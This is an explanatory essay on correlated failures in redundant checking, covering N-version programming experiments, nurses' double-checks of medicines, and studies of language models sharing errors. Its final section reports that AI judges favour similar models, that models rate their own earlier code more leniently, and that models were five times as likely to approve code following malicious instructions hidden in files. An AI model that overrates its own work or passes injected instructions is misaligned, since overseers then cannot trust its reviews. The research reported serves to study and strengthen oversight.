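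Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each author's program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs (0.005²). Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the rate under independence. In the formula for two checkers' joint miss rate, this corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.5. If the second author checked the first author's work by redoing it, comparing the results would expose only half of the first author's errors, rather than the 99.5% expected under independence.

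The results of voting can be even more disappointing. On an input of difficulty θ, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In every row below, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs.

| How difficulty is spread | Two versions both fail | Most of three versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input trips 0.5% of authors | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% of inputs trip 10% of authors | 0.05% | 0.14% |
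| 1% of inputs trip 50% of authors | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% of inputs trip 80% of authors | 0.4% | 0.56% |

When half of all authors get the hard inputs wrong, a vote among three or more versions is no better than a single version. If most authors get them wrong, voting makes things worse because the incorrect programs outvote the correct ones. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting reduces failures on average if no input makes more than half of the population of versions fail, although the reduction may be much smaller than if versions failed independently. In one of their illustrations, a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

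### Choosing different methods on purpose

The formula assumes that both authors come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input then has one difficulty for authors using method A and another for authors using method B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

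P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be negative if A's hard inputs are easy for B, and when it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Two programs are unlikely to fail together less often than independence predicts when most inputs are easy for everybody. Suppose that half of the hard 1% of inputs involve geometry and the other half timing. Programs written with method A fail on 90% of the geometry inputs and 10% of the timing inputs, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Two method A programs fail together on 0.41% of all inputs, while one program from each method fails together with the other on 0.09%. Mixing methods cuts joint failures by more than a factor of four, but the rate is still 36 times the 0.0025% that independence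 predicts. To beat independence, each method would have to fail on nearly all of one group and almost none of the other.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the evidence for negative covariance. The data from the Virginia and Irvine programs showed positive covariance. A different experiment showed negative covariance, but they called the case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project, because measuring it requires many programs written by each method.

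If programs written with development method B fail often enough, pairing one with a program written with method A may produce more joint failures than pairing two programs written with A, even though the two methods lead to different mistakes. For a vote among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods.

### The dispute with the method's advocates

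Avizienis and several of his former students denied that the 1986 experiment was a fair test. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length, answering each in turn, but Knight and Leveson wrote the reply and chose what to quote.

The broadest objection was that the students had followed a casual process. Avizienis argued that N-version programming was a rigorous discipline with rules for isolation, communication and documentation, and conjectured that following them would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its inventors had published it. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a better record than any published for the UCLA experiments. They had also isolated their programmers at least as well, since some were 3,000 miles apart.

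The critics had a more direct argument for independence in their own later experiment, in which teams at UCLA wrote six versions in six languages. Before acceptance, the experimenters removed 82 faults and found only one identical pair. But counting identical faults doesn't establish that the versions failed independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and those failures are what defeat a voter. In the Virginia and Irvine programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had often caused joint failures. The UCLA papers did not report a test of whether failures coincided. After acceptance, testing exposed five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

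Another dispute was about size. The launch interceptor specification was six pages long and one student had needed only 327 lines of code, whereas UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and its programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were small by industrial standards. They added that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a good answer to the claim that UCLA had more diversity, but it does not show how large systems behave. Knight and Leveson had conceded in their original paper that the result applied to one problem and to small pieces of software.

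The two sides also disagreed about what counts as failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the mistaken versions make similar errors, because otherwise there is no majority. Knight and Leveson counted a missing answer as a failure too. The better definition depends on whether the system can safely go without an answer. A railway can turn its signals red when two programs disagree, but an anti-missile system that gives no answer has failed. The choice of definition made no difference to Knight and Leveson's results, which were identical when the vote was repeated separately on each of the 241 true-or-false outputs.

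All the large experiments had used students, so neither side could say much about professionals. But one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

The strongest support for the 1986 result came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions of another program. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The development process resembled UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that analysed the failures.

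### What several versions still add

Redundancy can still improve reliability when programs do not fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues point out that votes among three of the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were less reliable than some single programs, so a developer could not have assumed that a particular trio would match the average.

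*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents running 23 different models each received the original specification and wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

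| Average failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One version | about 700 | 387 |
| Majority of three versions | about 40 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting helped both groups, but far less than multiplying the failure rates would predict. (The last row is calculated from the measured failure rates.) The average for the agents also obscures a large difference between trios. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than a single version. A developer who picked three agents at random would probably get a trio with no observed failures, but about one time in three, voting would bring no improvement.

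Using different programming languages did little to stop the agents from making the same mistakes. Shape of Code counted at least 424 inputs with joint failures within each language, and the totals for Pascal, Python and Rust were almost the same. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous, but the 1986 experimenters had found no ambiguity behind the students' common faults. If the newer explanation is right, adding authors has limited value while they all work from the same specification.

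Cost used to be the main practical objection, because writing N versions cost roughly N times as much as writing one. AI agents have weakened that objection. But keeping authors apart also has a drawback, which two aircraft makers weighed differently. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams separate would have meant limiting communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against requirements mistakes that every version would have inherited.

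## Double-checking medicines: when the second person already knows the answer

The programmers in the N-version experiments never saw one another's work. Nurses who check each other's doses usually stand side by side and talk, so the second nurse often hears the first nurse's answer before looking at the medicine. Researchers have studied these checks by watching nurses on hospital wards and by planting errors in simulations.

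### The rule and the two ways of following it

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them to a patient. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, a group that includes morphine. More than three-quarters required one for medicines given into a vein, for medicines given to children and for doses that need a complex calculation.

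For controlled drugs, the second nurse also makes it harder for a colleague to steal some of the medicine. Studies of double-checking have measured errors rather than theft, so they do not show whether it reduces theft.

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and identifies what is in the syringe without hearing the first nurse's conclusions. The two then compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of this information beforehand. In an example from *Independent Double Checks* (2019), by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says the syringe contains 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it.

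Suppose a doctor orders 2 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 8 kg. The correct dose is 16 mg, which is 1.6 ml of a solution containing 10 mg per ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 18 kg, draws up 3.6 ml and asks a colleague to confirm that this is 36 mg. The colleague agrees, because 3.6 ml does contain 36 mg. If the colleague had calculated the dose from the child's chart, they would have got 1.6 ml and noticed the difference.

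About 63% of the English policies required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it matters. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and only 4% thought staff always followed the policy. One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

### What the trials had shown by 2019

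The standard summary of the evidence is *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues published online in 2019. They found 13 studies and rated three of them as good quality. Six reported only how often nurses carried out the check, and the other seven compared errors with and without it. None measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

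The largest trial, from 1992, covered about 129,000 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. But the researchers relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports. Other studies have found errors in 20–25% of doses, so this trial probably missed most errors. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the other group. This would make double-checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

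Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks. In the single-check group, 91% missed a wrong dose and 46% missed a wrong vial. In the double-check group, 67% missed the wrong dose and none missed the wrong vial. However, the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group used insulin, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy requires.

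The following month, ISMP disputed the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It argued that all seven comparative studies had found fewer errors with double-checking. This is too generous, because in one of the seven, a study of 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks. ISMP's objection was stronger for the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, which Koyama and colleagues had counted as showing no significant association. The simulation's wrong-dose result was not statistically significant, but with 43 pairs, even a large benefit could fall short of significance.

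Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to tell whether double-checking is effective, but later writers have sometimes overstated their review as evidence against it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, a 2025 review, cites it as showing that double-checking is not effective.

### Watching 298 nurses

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied double-checking in a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards and recorded how they prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Apart from doses given at the wrong time, any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so many of the errors were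 minor.

The hospital's policy barred nurses from sharing details before or during a check, and a flow chart set out each nurse's role. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, nurses checked 36 (1%) independently. They did a primed check for 92.5% and skipped all or part of the check for the remaining 6.5%.

| Policy | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
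| Double check required | Double-checked | 3,332 | 72 |
| Double check required | Skipped all or part of it | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | Double-checked | 416 | 29 |
| Double check optional | Did not double-check | 1,161 | 37 |

When policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if nurses did the check than if they didn't, after adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Westbrook and colleagues could not determine whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

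Optional checks were more clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to ask for a check, and most of the difference was in dose errors. Only seven of these 416 checks were independent, so priming alone cannot explain why the required checks made so little difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. A nurse who asks because of a doubt may point a colleague to the doubtful step and listen to the answer, while one who is following a rule may only want a signature. But the study was not randomised, and the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in ways the observers did not record.

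### Later evidence, including a trial of independent checks

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a US paediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring most double checks. Errors and harm to patients did not differ before and after the change. The study covered 4,417 children over 40 months, according to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article that calls for an end to mandatory double-checking.

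Westbrook's group also ran a randomised simulation trial of independent checks, published in March 2026. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and prepared medicines under both single-checking and independent double-checking. The researchers had planted errors in the task.

| Nurses' clinical experience | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found with independent double-checking |
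|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent double-checking helped overall, but much less than it would have if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. A single nurse missed about 34% of the planted errors and pairs missed 22%, whereas multiplying the two nurses' miss rates gives about 11%. Under the formula for two checkers' joint miss rate, the correlation between their misses was about 0.5.

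Shared blind spots may account for only part of that. The less experienced nurses found fewer errors in pairs than alone. The difference was small enough to be chance, but a pair should have found at least as many errors as one nurse if both had worked as carefully as they did alone. According to Westbrook's article, nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs. This figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than single nurses.

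### Why the second nurse misses errors

The usual explanation for why primed checks are weak is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already heard. The second nurse looks for signs that the answer is right and stops after finding some. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, pairs that checked independently found both planted errors more often than pairs that primed each other. But the researchers did not assign pairs to a method, and only 21 pairs double-checked. The case for anchoring in hospitals therefore rests mostly on general psychology.

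Diffusion of responsibility means that each person makes less effort because somebody else will also look. Before 2026, the evidence for it in double-checking came mainly from interviews with nurses. The 2026 trial measured it by comparing nurses' performance when they checked alone and when they were the first of two checkers. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone. Making the checks independent does not solve this problem, because the first nurse still knows that a colleague will check the dose.

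Seniority can have a similar effect. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses raised a concern about the dose and then dropped it when a colleague wrongly reassured them.

Nurses may also check hurriedly and out of habit. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, high workloads and a lack of available colleagues among the reasons nurses do not follow the rule. The Sydney nurses were less likely to complete required checks on weekdays and on wards with an electronic system that made both nurses log in. These findings do not show how many errors nurses miss when they check under pressure. In a 2001 experiment cited by ISMP, however, pharmacy checkers caught 95% of planted errors regardless of their workload or how long they had been on shift.

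A double check can fail because nobody checks the step that went wrong, or because the checker misses the error. One study in Koyama and colleagues' review covered 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. Nurses there double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019) reports both kinds of failure. Nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step without noticing the error.

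### When a second nurse is worth the time

In Sydney, a double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that this used 133 nursing hours a day and cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time spent looking for a colleague. Waiting for a second nurse can also delay pain relief or antibiotics. Independent checks take even longer, and most nurses in the 2026 trial said these checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

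The main argument for keeping the rule is that a few medicines can kill a patient if the dose is wrong. None of these studies was designed to detect very rare errors. If one dose in 10,000 were a fatal overdose, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none among the 3,563 doses that required a double check in Sydney. ISMP therefore recommends independent checks for a short list of high-risk medicines and tasks, such as intravenous insulin and chemotherapy. It opposes requiring them for every dangerous drug or every child, because nurses with too many checks to do will do them badly.

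ISMP estimates that an independent check can reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This assumes that the checker catches 95% of errors, a figure from studies of pharmacies. Nurses in the bedside simulations usually did worse, although double-checking caught every wrong vial in the study by Douglass and colleagues. Nurses are also more likely to catch some kinds of error than others. A nurse who repeats a colleague's calculation will rarely make the same slip in arithmetic, but a misleading label on a vial may mislead them both. Knight and Leveson's programmers had the same problem with the hard parts of their task.

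A hospital should therefore ask what a second nurse can catch that nothing else will. A barcode scanner is better at confirming that the drug matches the prescription, while a person may be better at noticing that an infusion pump is set to the wrong rate. ISMP describes how a doctor, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area while nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the correct day of treatment. Checking the day would be more useful than repeating the calculation.

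*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, offers some evidence for double-checking every drug. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked the preparation of all drugs. But units that did not double-check preparation at all were not significantly worse than those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. Units may also have introduced selective checks because they had noticed more errors.

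A five-year British programme that began in January 2025 may settle some of this. It will develop a safer form of single-checking and trial it on real wards to see whether it saves money without increasing harm (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, 2025).

If a hospital keeps the double check, the second nurse should start with the prescription, the patient's details and the prepared medicine, and reach an answer before hearing the first nurse's. One English policy already has the second person do the calculation before confirming the first person's result. The same order would suit a reviewer who now starts with an AI agent's own account of its code, or an analyst who may adopt an agent's point of view while reading its records. The first nurse's explanation is still useful after the nurses compare answers, because it may reveal a recent change to the prescription or the step where one of them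 went wrong.

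## Language models that make the same mistakes

A misleading label can fool two nurses who check it separately. Language models can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's reasoning, though the cause is less visible. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so a model that reviews another model's work may be wrong about the same things. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured these shared mistakes on exam questions, fact-checking and software specifications.

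### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these measurements in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared more than 350 models, mostly using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran one, and Stanford University ran the other, Helm. Both used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and computer science.

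Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, though some have as few as three. The chance of random agreement on a question with k options is 1/(k − 1), which averages 12.7% across the Hugging Face questions.

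| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

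The three increases come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On Helm, an average pair of models from different developers gives the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. This rises to 62% if the models share a developer, and to 74% if they instead have different developers but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. If a company replaces a reviewer from the same developer with a more accurate one from elsewhere, the new reviewer would make fewer mistakes overall, but it could be more likely to give the same wrong answer as the first model when both are wrong.

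Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They also asked 20 models to score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the scores with ones they had assigned themselves. The errors of two models from different developers had an average correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to more firms helped applicants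 much less than it would have if the firms had decided independently.

The leaderboard figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The agreement has several possible causes. Some questions have one tempting wrong option, which would attract unrelated models just as hard inputs make separate programmers fail together. Errors in the answer key would also raise the figure, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. The cause matters less than the result to a company that compares two models' answers to find errors. On Helm, that comparison would miss about 60% of the questions both models got wrong.

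### CAPA and judges that favour similar models

A measure called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image-recognition programs with people, captures how often two models fail on the same questions. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

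Error consistency is the extra agreement as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. Then c_obs is 0.84, c_exp is 0.68, and κ is 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, κ equals r, the correlation in the formula for two checkers' joint miss rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a refined measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its first choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their first choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

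CAPA has the same form as κ, but with different terms. The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If the two models in the example always answer with certainty, choose among four options and give the same wrong answer on 9 of their 12 joint errors, CAPA is 0.45. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than their accuracies predict, and a negative value means that they agree less.

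Developers often use one language model, called the judge, to grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms, multiple choice and free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

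All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This is partly because good judges tend to resemble good models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% compared with 41%).

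Kim and colleagues showed one way this can happen by using each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models because a judge cannot credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A separate experiment suggested that differences between models are useful in training. When a small model labelled training examples for a larger one, the larger one improved more on tasks where the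 two had initially been less alike.

These results are correlations. To show that similarity to a judge causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and Goel and colleagues knew of no good way to do this. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so their results may not apply to reviews of long programs or reports.

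### When a model grades its own work

A model acting as a judge may approve a wrong answer because it can't detect the error, and it would then approve the same answer from any source. Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge rates its own output above equally good work by others. Switching to a different judge removes self-preference, but it catches the missed errors only if the new judge can detect them.

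Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and they linked this ability to a preference for that text, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Many early studies compared the marks a judge model gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers. Higher marks for its own answers are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because a strong model's answers may deserve them. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both make this objection, and the second compares the judge's marks with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers.

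*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates a model's bias toward its own answers from their quality by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places. A model that writes excellent answers isn't counted as biased for ranking them highly if the outside judges do the same.

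Self-preference appears to vary widely between models. *UDA* (2025) reports that, relative to other judges, some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% and some underrated them by as much as 38%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found that all of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly.

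One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges favour familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this explanation by comparing outputs of similar perplexity. On its scale, 1 means no self-preference. Among the outputs most familiar to the judge, the score was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, so familiarity does not fully explain self-preference, at least for code. The preference was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own, reaching 1.88 on the programming benchmark.

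Khullar and colleagues studied a narrower effect that matters more for automated review. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same action at different places in a conversation. In one version, a code change appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In others, the model had just written the change and rated it either in the same reply or in its next one.

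Models gave their work higher ratings when it appeared in their own earlier output, and the increase was larger for code that was wrong. In one test, Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated code changes that passed their tests from those that failed. A score of 1 means every passing change was rated higher than every failing one, and guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the change in a new conversation, 0.92 when the change was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files it had read.

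Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work in the same conversation, and it was much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own actions. Starting the review in a new conversation is an easy way to avoid this bias and doesn't require another vendor's model, but it doesn't address mistakes that come from the model's weights.

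### A fact-checking test with three model families

In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested whether using models from different families reduces shared errors. Their study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Every model received the same evidence for a claim and could not search for more. It had to classify the claim as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence or lacking enough information.

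The judges were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with about 9 billion and 27 billion weights. Pavlíček and colleagues calculated the error consistency of every pair of judges.

| Pair of judges | Error consistency | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
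| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | 0.52 | 109 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Gemma 31B and Nemotron 30B | 0.51 | 104 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

The two models with the most similar errors came from different families. The two Qwen models' errors overlapped about as much as those of three of the other mixed-family pairs, so family was a poor predictor of which models would make the same mistakes.

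The 27B Qwen judge gave about 141 wrong verdicts. Comparing its verdicts with Gemma's would have exposed fewer than one in five of these errors, because Gemma usually gave the same wrong answer. Comparing them with the smaller Qwen's would have exposed slightly more than half. Both comparisons would have produced a similar number of false alarms, where the 27B judge was right and the other model was wrong (about 20 with the smaller Qwen and 16 with Gemma).

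The larger models often made the same mistake of declining to decide. One claim said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge and Gemma both answered that there was not enough information. The instructions had asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models may have followed them more strictly than the fact-checkers applied their own standard. The overlap of 0.78 may therefore be due as much to the models' similar caution as to gaps in knowledge that they share.

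Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure they called a Tribunal. Some model roles propose quotations from the evidence for or against the claim. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing what the proposer thought it showed. Ordinary code derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or the Tribunal abstains. Hiding the proposer's view guards against priming. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which a judge's score moved towards an earlier score, even after the experimenters told the judge to disregard the earlier one.

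They expected a Gemma auditor to catch more of the Qwen models' errors than a Qwen auditor would. They tested this on claims that the 27B Qwen judge had got wrong and on which the Tribunal reached a verdict. The Tribunal was also wrong on 24 of 52 claims (46%) with the 27B Qwen model as auditor, and on 32 of 59 (54%) with Gemma. The difference was small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that changing model families helps.

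Of the auditors, the smaller Qwen, a 9B model, made errors least similar to those of the 27B model. When it audited the 27B model's proposals, replacing the 27B judge's verdicts with the Tribunal's raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, the largest improvement from any Tribunal arrangement. However, the 9B model also gave 186 correct verdicts when it judged alone, and it took less time.

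Pavlíček and colleagues ran each arrangement once on claims from a single dataset, and could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five to eight percentage points. They compressed all four models to run on one machine and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. They also developed the instructions on the 9B model, which may have favoured it. They planned the auditor comparison in advance, but not the comparison of errors between judges. The result is a good reason to doubt that different model families fail independently, but it doesn't show that Gemma's and Qwen's errors would overlap as much on other work.

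### Writing one specification in two languages

A developer can also try to reduce shared errors by changing the task instead of the model. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with software specifications written in a form that a computer can reason about. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, one model writes each specification in two purpose-built languages. Another program, called a solver, then tries to prove that the two versions mean the same thing. If it succeeds, the specification is accepted.

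If a model writes many specifications and the most common meaning is kept, a shared mistake can outvote the right answer, as with N-version programs. In one task, a program had to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications, 5 were correct, but 8 would have won the vote despite sharing a flaw that allowed the program to return −1 even when such a position existed.

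Dai and colleagues built a new pair of languages for each task. The model first wrote ten ordinary specifications, and a program cut them into fragments that became the vocabulary of the two languages. For the condition "if the list is sorted, return −1", one language might have a single term for "if the list is sorted", followed by a gap, while the other might have separate terms for "if" and "the list is sorted". The program chose the cuts so that each specification had a different structure in each language, so the model could not write the second version by replacing individual words in the first.

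The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash on two sets of programming tasks. They counted how often a pair of wrong specifications had the same meaning.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong meaning, both in an ordinary specification language | 25.23% | 10.07% |
| Same wrong meaning, one in each purpose-built language | 21.88% | 5.72% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, by voting | 73% | 49% |
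| Tasks with an accepted specification, using two languages | 30% | 9% |

The overlap fell by about an eighth on HumanEval+ and by more than two-fifths on LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are harder. These reductions came from one model working in two languages, without a second vendor. The accepted specifications also caught more faulty programs. On HumanEval+, those that allowed the correct results rejected 98.6% of them, compared with 92.8% for the best rival method. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%.

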